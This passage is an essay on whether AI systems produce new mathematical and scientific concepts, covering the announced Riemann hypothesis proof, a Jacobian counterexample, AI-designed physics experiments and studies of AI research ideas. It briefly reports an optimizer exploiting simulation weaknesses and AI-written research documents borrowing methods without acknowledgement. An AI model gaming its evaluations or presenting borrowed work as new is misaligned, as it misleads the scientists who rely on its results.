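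Within days, Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised δ to 0.014 by tightening every step of the argument. This amounts to about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. By early July, according to *What's new*, the best value was about 0.036, still far below the upper limit of 1/3.

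A more revealing result concerns sums and products. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different pairwise sums but 42 different products. The powers of 2 from 1 to 512 have 19 different products but 55 sums, the most that ten numbers can have. Erdős conjectured that every large set A has close to the maximum of one or the other, so that

max(number of sums, number of products) ≥ |A|^(2 − o(1))

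where |A| is the size of the set and o(1) shrinks to zero as the set grows. Still in May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, disproved this for the real numbers. Their sets lie in number fields whose degree grows with the size of the set, roughly as its logarithm. They multiply the members of a set with few sums by the members of a set with few products, which saves a little in each dimension, and then let the number of dimensions grow. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers, which Erdős cared about most.

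Bloom and colleagues write that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try number fields of large degree. The main ideas in the new proof were their own, and GPT-5.5 Pro contributed one short lemma. The counterexample helped partly by encouraging them. Bloom told *New Scientist* that people try harder once they know something might be possible. But they also used the counterexample's central idea, and a later result shows that they needed it. Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that the same kind of construction in any fixed field obeys the conjecture.

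This is good evidence that growing the degree is a concept and not just a trick for one problem. It achieves results that fixed fields cannot, it applies to a different question, and mathematicians who learned it have used it to prove something new. It also has a name. Cosmin Pohoata calls raising the degree "vertical amplification" and Erdős's method of adding primes "horizontal amplification". The case is weakest on historical novelty, because number theorists had already used fields of growing degree for other purposes, including sphere packing.

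Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the concept to two related problems, the number of different distances in the plane and the number of unit distances in three dimensions. Each suitable prime factor doubles the number of choices for unit distances in the plane, but for different distances a prime factor of size p improves the count by a ratio of only about 1 + 1/p, or 1% when p is 101. This is too little to make up for what is lost by using a larger field.

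The blog Computational Complexity (2026) judged that the ideas needed for the human sum-product proof already existed, but that the right combination was hard to find and algebraic number theory was not a standard tool for such questions. Others had judged the model's proof in much the same terms. If these are reasons to deny that the model produced a new concept, they also apply to Bloom and colleagues.

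Tao thinks the discovery could have come in smaller steps. Anthropic's Mythos model later helped find a construction between Erdős's and OpenAI's, in which the degree and the number of primes grow together. It uses fields made by adding many square roots, which need much less theory, and gives about n^(1 + c / log log log n) pairs. Tao can easily imagine a person or an AI finding this construction first and somebody then improving it with Golod and Shafarevich's towers. *Integral points on norm–one tori*, an unsigned note on Anthropic's website, gives another weak refutation that uses growing degree but gets its steps of length 1 differently. Because the note is undated, it is not proof that a second system found the idea independently.

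AI systems also contributed ideas to the work that followed. In July, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) credited GPT-5.6 Pro with "the decisive new idea", a choice of lattice that improved an exponent from 4/5 to the best possible value, 2/3. The mathematicians had been missing this step, but they were already planning to use number fields, so it was a smaller step than the one in May.

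### A counterexample that people explained afterwards

The Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches small volumes near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two nearby points to the same place. Keller conjectured that polynomial formulas can also undo such a map, which would mean that it never sends distant points to the same place either.

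Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on 20 July 2026. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Writing u for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

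y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A student can check this by hand, but the formulas don't explain why the map works. In a second post on What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao estimates that about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map.

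Mathematicians soon explained most of it. In Tao's version, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) arises in three ways, because any of its three factors could have been the linear one, so you can't recover the original pair from the product alone. But if the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and you can track which root came from the linear polynomial. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, which Keller's conjecture ruled out for maps on ordinary space.

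The pairs of polynomials form a more complicated space, so Tao restricts them to a three-dimensional slice that polynomial formulas can turn into ordinary space. There are essentially three kinds of slice, and only one works. Tao can verify this by calculation, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

The counterexample, like FunSearch's sets of points, is a single object of a type that was already specified, in this case by Keller's question. The connection with multiplying polynomials is a more reusable idea, but the published formulas do not show whether Claude Fable had that idea.

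## The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and extended it to complex numbers s for which the series itself has no finite sum. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann thought it very probable that all its other zeros lie on one line, where the real part of s is 1/2. These zeros control the gap between the number of primes up to x and a standard estimate of that number. Up to a million, for example, the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the gap never grows much faster than √x. A single zero with real part 0.6 would push it to about x^0.6 again and again, which is a hundred times larger than √x when x is 10^20.

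On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions.

### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with a short announcement. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a version in ordinary language ran to 60,000 pages and that Alpöge expected most of them to prove unnecessary. Alpöge had joked that it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

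A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors. Two programs confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. Separate checks in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

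On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. They had removed more than 99% of the code in five days, so Alpöge was right that most of it was unnecessary. Aryal found that other AI-written Lean proofs reuse their intermediate results much less than they could, and the original proof seems to be an extreme case of this.

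### Who proposed what

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the evidence about who had which idea, which is Alpöge's own account. Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two ideas from a toy setting, one of which was new and greatly simplified the proof of a known analogue of the hypothesis. He guided the work to the corresponding case for ordinary numbers. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He mentions tens of surprising steps and singles out one, Claude's suggestion for the length of a chain of operations called theta lifts.

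Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he admits he has little mastery of some of the theory the proof uses. For those parts, he loosely paraphrases an AI summary that he says might make no sense. Claude also compiled the timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. Its first entry is a version of an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and Mowshowitz attributes that version to an OpenAI announcement. So the starting material probably included another company's AI results as well as Alpöge's ideas.

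### Multiplicity for whole numbers

Stepanov introduced his method in 1969 for an easier problem. It concerns equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1 in clock arithmetic, where the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, for some prime p, and then start again. For this equation, the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis is that the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. When p is 5 there are 8 solutions, and the difference of 3 is within the limit of about 4.5.

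Stepanov's method builds a polynomial that is zero at every value of x for which the equation has a solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so D limits the number of such values. To get a tighter limit, Stepanov made each zero count several times. The polynomial (x − 2)³, for instance, has a zero of multiplicity 3 at 2. If N values of x are all zeros of multiplicity m, then

N ≤ D / m

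A higher multiplicity requires a higher degree, so there is a best compromise. Leaving out constants, the limit exceeds the expected number by about

m + p/m

For p near 10,000, this excess is 1,010 when m is 10, 200 when m is 100, and 1,010 when m is 1,000. The excess is smallest when the multiplicity m is about √p, and it is then also about the size of √p, as the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis requires.

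Mathematicians detect a repeated zero by taking derivatives, because a polynomial's slope is also zero there. Whole numbers have no slope, which is the main obstacle to using the method on ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude overcame this obstacle with theta lifts.

A theta function is a series such as

1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …

whose exponents are the square numbers. It has hidden symmetries, and number theorists call functions with symmetries of this kind automorphic forms. A theta lift uses a theta function to turn one automorphic form into another with a different group of symmetries. The proof applies one lift after another to forms chosen so that high powers of certain primes divide the numbers attached to them. These are primes that do not split in a larger number system, as 3 and 7 do not among the Gaussian integers. Divisibility by 7³ is to a whole number roughly what a triple zero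 is to a polynomial, and every lift adds more divisibility.

Claude suggested that a sum over primes up to X needs a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

### Squeezing the error

The lifted forms span a volume in a space with many dimensions, and the proof bounds this volume from both sides. Divisibility makes the forms unusually short, which gives an upper bound. The lower bound generalizes the fact that a whole number other than 0 has a size of at least 1. Roughly,

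H − C ≤ V ≤ H − m × E + C

where V is the logarithm of the volume, averaged over the dimensions, and H is a huge main term. E is the error in the prime sum, m is now the number of lifts, and C stands for everything the estimates lose along the way. Since H appears on both sides, it cancels, and nobody has to calculate it. What remains is

m × E ≤ 2C

If C were 5 with 100 lifts, E could be at most 0.1. Longer chains reduce the error at first, but part of C grows with the square of m, so very long chains make the bound worse. The best length is again near the square root, and it gives an error of the size that the Riemann hypothesis requires.

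The squeeze limits the error only from above. In *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas of the argument, Bartosz Naskręcki gives the bound as x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as you like. An upper bound is enough to rule out zeros to the right of Riemann's line, because any such zero would make the error swing far in both directions. It also rules out zeros to the left, because each would have a mirror image to the right.

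### Old theory and new ideas

Much of the proof's material is old. On the day of the release, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and automorphic forms. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it contained basically all the number theory of the last 50 years. Both were first impressions, and Nuccio was reacting to an AI-led analysis of the code. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also drew on a great deal of existing theory, and people don't usually consider it less original for that.

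In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure this breadth. With Claude's help, he compared five proofs written in Lean, two found with AI and three by people. He divided mathematics into 35 fields by clustering about 30,000 highly cited papers, then assigned each Lean file to a field based on the names in it. By his measure, the Riemann proof covers the most fields of the five (12) and has the highest share of links between steps that join different fields (29%).

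Zador warns that he is not a mathematician, that the analysis was automatic, and that he sorted two of the other proofs more roughly. Another map of the same code, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used automatic field labels that matched a language model's reading only about half the time. Zador's method was different but could have a similar error rate. The proof's enormous length also gave it more chances to draw on another field. Zador's map couldn't have revealed a new concept, because it assigned every file to one of 35 existing fields.

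The best candidate for a new concept is replacing multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts whose length increases with X. Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both about half a century old, and mathematicians had chained lifts before for other purposes, but this use of a chain and its increasing length seem to be new. Alpöge writes that ideas from the toy setting "led us to examine chaining theta lifts", so the credit for the chain is shared.

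Claude's choice of √X as the length of the chain seems less mysterious given that Stepanov's best multiplicity is √p. Once lifts replace multiplicity, the square root is the obvious guess. Alpöge expects the suggestion to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he also asks what else the length could have been. Taking a chain of that length seriously was probably harder than guessing it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture also depended on letting a quantity grow that people usually keep fixed.

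The proof is a recombination if the elements include all of modern number theory and the operations include carrying a method over by analogy. It still weakens Gangloff's case, which relied partly on AI's best-known results being single objects, because it is a long argument for a general statement. However, the system did not find the proof alone.

The method has also worked on some neighbouring problems. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended it to whole families of number fields, though the result still depends on three published theorems. Alpöge had expected an extension of this kind. This extension is a shorter step than the one from unit distances to sums and products.

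### What Tao had expected

Before November, many people thought proving the Riemann hypothesis would require a deep new insight. According to Zador, Tao said in March that a problem like this would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October, Tao said on a podcast that AI still couldn't make headway on the problem. He thought it needed something beyond current AI, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

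The October forecast failed within five weeks, but the March forecast may turn out to be right. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, but the link between Stepanov's multiplicity and chains of theta lifts could be the kind of connection Tao had in mind. Tao was not unusually pessimistic about AI. Mowshowitz notes that the forecasting site Metaculus gave 2035 as the expected date just before the announcement, and a date in the 2040s as recently as July.

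McBurnett quotes Alpöge as saying that "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment". On this view, the proof doesn't supply the concepts that would make the theorem easy, but mathematicians can use it to look for them.

### Whether an unread proof is a proof

Mathematicians were already arguing about AI proofs of major problems. On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal.

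In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) develop the philosophical side of this complaint. They distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without understanding why the theorem was true, but AI can produce the first without the second. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a Lean file may answer a question without solving the problem, since a solution has to be both correct and intelligible.

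*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* applies this to Alpöge's result. Its strongest point is that mathematicians who follow a proof can check the reasoning for themselves, but with 17 million lines of code they have to trust the software.

Mathematicians also rely on results that no single person can check, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. But different people understand different parts of that proof, whereas in late November nobody could explain large parts of Alpöge's. Still, trusting software that anyone can rerun, with several independent checkers, is probably safer than trusting a few overworked referees.

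A rival manuscript failed in the opposite way, since people could read it but it did not establish the theorem. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page claimed proof, written without AI, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

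The number theorist Brian Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a number theorist's blog, disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. It says Conrad's view comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. The post compares Alpöge to someone who found a book in a library and took it off the shelf, though Persiflage later regretted that this made Alpöge sound passive. The post concludes that now that everyone has the book, "the work on RH can begin".

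Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "proof". De Toffoli and Duede can accept that the theorem is true, and Persiflage agrees that understanding is the goal. If a proof must give people insight, the same 76,000 lines of code could become a proof later, unchanged, when somebody explains them. That makes "proof" an awkward label for the code but a reasonable one for what mathematicians want from it. Whether Claude formed a new concept is a separate question, because a concept can be useful before anyone else understands it.

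### From the first proof to the right one

In his August essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) had warned that people might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain. He describes five stages in solving a problem. Someone has to produce a proof, verify it and write it up clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest it, or absorb it into their own work. The last and slowest stage is canonicalization, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and becomes part of the standard theory.

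New concepts often take shape in those last stages. Galois used groups around 1830, but mathematicians took decades to arrive at the definition students now learn. If something similar happens here, it may be hard to say whether the eventual concept belongs to Claude or to the people who tidied up its proof. Tao also points out that AI systems owe their success in mathematics to training on theories that earlier mathematicians had put into standard form.

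Tao doubts that AI can do all of the later work. AI-written explanations tend to dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the interesting ones. Polishing an explanation can also remove what he calls natural friction, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which warns readers that a step is hard. He wants mathematicians to reward digestion more and being first less. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) similarly proposes giving a "motivated explanation" academic credit comparable to what proofs of open problems have traditionally earned.

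Some of this work began within days, much of it with AI. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide for the original zeta function, and by 22 November the guide had grown to 265 pages. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett lists two shorter accounts: Rubinstein's 45-page outline of Sernau's version, and a 73-page reconstruction by Jimmie Adriazola, who states which steps he still takes on trust.

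Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about the proof. The next day, Holtz (2026) published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a short derivation that follows Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's exposition. It shows how a one-sided bound on a sum over primes excludes the unwanted zeros, and it restates what remains to be proved in a simpler form, but it does not derive the bound itself.

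So Rubinstein's guide and Holtz's paper both give a readable route from the bound to the hypothesis, but neither proves the bound. The proof of the bound uses the chains of theta lifts, so any new concept is most likely to be there. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' move 37. Go players have had ten years to study AlphaGo's move, while mathematicians have had two weeks with the proof. McBurnett reports that in late November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

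## Hypotheses and designs in the natural sciences

A computer program designed a physics experiment that looked impossible with the parts it used. In 2016, a group in Vienna worked out why it was possible and turned the explanation into a new technique.

### Entanglement by path identity

The program, MELVIN, combined standard laboratory components into experiments meant to produce entangled photons, particles of light that share a single quantum state even when they are far apart. One design gave three photons a more complex form of entanglement than the physicists thought its components allowed. In *Entanglement by Path Identity*, Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016) report noticing that the design used its crystals in an unusual way. They then let the program use more crystals with overlapping paths, removed most of the other components, and found that the program could still solve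 such problems. They kept simplifying until they could see the principle behind the design.

A suitable crystal in a laser beam occasionally emits a pair of photons. The simplest version of the technique uses four crystals and four paths:

| Crystal | Paths of its two photons | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c | horizontal |
| 2 | b and d | horizontal |
| 3 | a and b | vertical |
| 4 | c and d | vertical |

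The laser is weak enough that the crystals almost never produce more than two photon pairs at once, and the physicists count only the cases with one photon in each path. Two pairs can arise in ten ways, six in which two different crystals each produce a pair and four in which one crystal produces both. If crystals 1 and 3 each produce a pair, for example, path a gets two photons and path d gets none, so the case doesn't count. Only two of the ten ways count: crystals 1 and 2 give four horizontal photons, and crystals 3 and 4 give four vertical ones.

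The physicists also align the crystals so precisely that a photon's path and timing carry no trace of which crystal it came from. Quantum mechanics then requires adding the two possibilities together:

(|HHHH⟩ + |VVVV⟩) / √2

H and V stand for horizontal and vertical. The four photons are now entangled, although no crystal emitted an entangled pair. The usual method starts with entangled pairs and then erases the information about which crystal each photon came from, whereas in the new method that information never exists.

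Both ingredients of the technique were old. In 1991, Zou, Wang and Mandel overlapped a path from one crystal with a path from another, and a common source of entangled photon pairs is a special case of the new technique. But nobody had used the idea to entangle many photons until Krenn and colleagues extended it to larger numbers of photons and to properties with more than two possible values. The technique is therefore a recombination, and it also counts as a concept by the four tests. It does new work, it carries over to other cases, and people have learned it. Only the remaining test, absence from the record, is debatable, because of the 1991 experiment.

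MELVIN probably did not have the concept. It examined about 100 million experiments and output a list of components. Nothing in the program represented the principle, whereas AlphaZero's network at least contains vectors that researchers can extract and test. People formed the concept by asking why the design MELVIN found worked.

They have since used the concept in better programs. Scientific American reports that Krenn's group needed days or weeks to understand MELVIN's designs, but almost no time to understand those of a successor called THESEUS, which represents experiments as graphs.

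A later program, PyTheus, applied path identity where the physicists had not thought to use it. Physicists had known since 1993 how to entangle two photons that never met, by preparing two entangled pairs and making a joint measurement on one photon from each. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used PyTheus to search for the best way to do this and got an unrecognizable design. Krenn told Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that he "was convinced that it must be wrong". The design needed neither the entangled pairs nor the joint measurement.

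Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) built the PyTheus design in *Entangling independent particles by path identity*. The two photons' state matched the intended one with a fidelity of 0.868, where 1 is perfect. In a Bell test, the photons scored 2.27 ± 0.08, above the maximum average of 2 for photons that carry only fixed instructions. The entanglement exists only in runs where detectors also register two helper photons. With one helper undetected, the fidelity dropped to 0.614, still above the 0.5 needed to show entanglement. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) extends the method to more complex states, again with designs from PyTheus.

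### Detectors that nobody fully understands

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space, and the LIGO observatory detects them by comparing laser light from two arms, each four kilometres long. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a computer search for better layouts. The search started from a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to 463 adjustable numbers. Making a mirror fully transparent amounts to removing it, so the program could change the layout by adjusting these numbers. It ran a thousand optimizations in parallel, kept the best results and removed parts that made no difference.

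For a fair comparison, they also optimized the settings of Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors, for each range of frequencies. A design could therefore outperform Voyager only by having a better layout, and more than 50 designs did. For signals from the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimized Voyager. It could therefore detect these signals from 4.1 times as far away, which means covering about 69 (4.1³) times the volume and detecting about 69 times as many events.

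These figures come from simulations, and optimizers exploit weaknesses in a simulation. When the researchers tested sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program placed narrow peaks at exactly those frequencies. Some simplified designs also had unacceptable thermal noise until the researchers lengthened certain parts and optimized again.

Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that one of the designs took months to understand. It sent the light through an extra three-kilometre ring, probably using a method for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Another design, for supernovae, amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Krenn and colleagues describe this as a new generalization of the optical spring, a known effect in which light pushes on a mirror. So the search produced at least one useful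 extension of an existing concept.

But explaining parts of a design is different from understanding the whole. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, write that after half a year of analysis the team could calculate what the designs do but still could not see why they work. They expect this to become more common. They also argue that any design that beats the best human ones must contain ideas that people could learn. That seems too strong, because a design might outperform them through hundreds of small adjustments that work well together, without containing any idea that would be useful elsewhere.

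### Programs that write general rules

In all these cases, people had to do the generalizing. Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) tried to automate this in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*. Their system writes a short computer program that builds an experiment of any size, rather than designing a single experiment. They compare this to the instruction "move forward, then turn left by 360/N degrees, N times", which can draw a triangle, a square or any other regular polygon.

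Calculating which quantum state an experiment produces is routine, but designing an experiment that produces a given state is hard. So Arlt and colleagues generated 56 million random programs, calculated the first three states each would produce, and trained a 133-million-parameter transformer to recover the program from the states. They then gave it the first three states from each of 20 families that interest physicists. For 16 of these families, nobody knew a general rule or whether one existed.

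For six families, the system found rules that kept working on larger cases. Four of these rules were already known and two were new. For eight families, it failed to match even the first few states, and for the rest it matched the three examples but failed beyond them. *Meta-design* (Gragera Garcés, 2026) reports that the team checked the new rules by simulation but that nobody had built the experiments.

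A rule of this kind is closer to a concept than a single design is, because it covers endlessly many cases and a physicist can read it. Its elements and operations are explicit: photon sources placed where paths cross, plus a loop. People chose this language and the families, but the machine found the pattern on its own.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did something similar in theoretical physics, producing a formula for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. According to Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), physicists chose a special case in which certain interactions, long assumed to be zero, are not, and worked out the answers for small numbers of gluons by hand. The model simplified these expressions and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then proved the formula in about 12 hours. The paper distinguishes the models' work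 from the conceptual step of knowing where to look, which built on earlier human work.

### Instrument, muse or agent

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes three roles a machine can have. As an instrument, it shows scientists things they cannot observe directly, as simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein did. As a source of inspiration, it produces something surprising that people then explain and generalize. As an agent, it understands for itself.

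Krenn and colleagues take their definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognize without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands path identity can see at once that crystals 1 and 3 will not contribute. Because it is unclear what "without exact calculation" means for a computer, they propose a test based on teaching. The machine explains a theory to a student, and a referee questions the machine and the student separately. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the machine counts as understanding the theory.

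In 2022 they knew of no machine in the third role. Path identity is a clear case of the second, and the fragment-length marker for Alzheimer's would be another if it is confirmed. The detectors only partly fit the second role, since people have explained some of their techniques but not the whole designs. Arlt's system does more of the generalizing itself, but it cannot answer questions about its rules.

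Language models can answer questions, so a current model might well pass the test on textbook physics. That would show understanding in the sense of de Regt and Dieks but not originality. A model would show both only if it passed the test on a theory it had produced itself.

### The gene-transfer hypothesis

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. King describes it as a group of agents that generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. Unlike MELVIN, it can produce written hypotheses with reasons for them.

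Its best-known test came from José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London. They study fragments of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to the host, and a given tail fits only certain bacteria. The fragments make their own heads but no tails, and the question was how the same fragments still get into many species of bacteria. The team's experiments had shown that the heads pick up tails from phages that infect different species, but the team had not yet published this result.

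The researchers gave the system a page of background, the question and some earlier papers. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the heads attach to tails from a wide range of phages.

*New Scientist* then pointed out that the input included a 2023 paper by the same team, which had already shown that the fragments take phage tails. Penadés agreed that all the pieces had been published, though they were scattered. Reaching the answer then required the small step of dropping the team's assumption that the fragments could take tails only from phages in the same cell.

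Du Sautoy's rule for transformations is to drop a constraint, and the assumption here had held back experts in the field. But the system may never have made that assumption, just as AlphaGo Zero never learned the conventions it broke. Either way, the hypothesis was new, correct and useful, and it was made entirely of existing concepts.

This kind of discovery is older than language models. King recounts that in 1986 Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked fish oil to thinner blood and others linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, but none linked fish oil to Raynaud's. He proposed that connection. Swanson was chaining published findings together, so this is recombination in the strict sense. Such recombination still benefits science because nobody can read all the papers.

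### How experts rate AI research ideas

One success doesn't show how often an AI system produces good ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared human and AI ideas in language processing. In the study, 49 researchers each wrote one idea, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. Then 79 experts reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, but the AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility.

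Most of the participating researchers thought of their idea on the spot, so the human ideas were not their best. The system's ideas were also less varied than its score suggests, since only about 200 of the 4,000 it generated per topic were distinct.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues then tested whether the ratings held after the ideas were carried out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which experts reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure, including novelty. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. With 43 projects the final order is uncertain, but the larger drop for the AI ideas is fairly good evidence that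 their initial ratings were too high.

*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) asked 13 experts to search for earlier work that resembled 50 AI-written research documents, instead of rating the documents' novelty. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one, without acknowledgement, and they checked these cases with the earlier papers' authors. With only 50 documents, the true share could plausibly be from 14% to 37%. Reviewers who aren't looking for a source can evidently miss one, so some of the ideas that Si's reviewers considered novel may also have been borrowed.

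### The refutability gap

Those experts could search the published literature, but nobody outside the companies can search the training data of commercial models. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that claims that language models have produced new science therefore fail Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim must be possible to refute. Developers also keep updating the models, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Scientists don't report failed attempts, and they rarely publish the full conversation, so readers cannot tell whether the scientist or the model had the idea.

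Reporting only successes can make an AI system seem far more reliable than it is. Suppose 200 laboratories each ask a system one hard question, and it gives four of them (2%) a correct new answer. If those four announce a discovery and the other 196 say nothing, readers see four successes and no failures.

In the June revision, retitled *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel adds that it is often the user, not the model, who declares a result new, after the model reports that it searched and found no earlier source. He wants anyone who credits a discovery to an AI system to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model and the full transcript. He thinks the data matter most and the transcript is the easiest to provide. IBM has released the first three for its Granite models.

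Mossel is right about the missing evidence, but "cannot be refuted" goes too far. Anyone who finds an earlier source can refute a claim of novelty, as happened with the Erdős problems that GPT-5 had supposedly solved in 2025. Outsiders cannot, however, confirm novelty. Even searchable data would help only partly, as Mossel concedes, because it may contain the same idea in different words. Historical-cutoff models only reduce this problem.

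The physics systems largely avoid this problem. MELVIN and the detector search did not learn from papers, and Arlt's transformer trained only on random programs that its makers generated. None of them could have copied an idea from an obscure thesis, so physicists only have to check whether the result is new to physics. People still supplied the components and the simulators, which limits what these systems can find.

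### From hypotheses to experiments

According to King, a robot called Adam was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycle of forming hypotheses and testing them in physical experiments. Adam studied yeast genes in the 2000s. It stated its hypotheses in a logical language that its designers had written, so it could propose only what that language had terms for.

Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, writes its hypotheses in English. Ghareeb and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint and published the work in 2026. They asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain retinal cells clear waste and suggested drugs that might do so. People tested the drugs on cultured cells, and Robin analysed the results and suggested more drugs. The best candidate was ripasudil, which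 doctors already prescribe for glaucoma.

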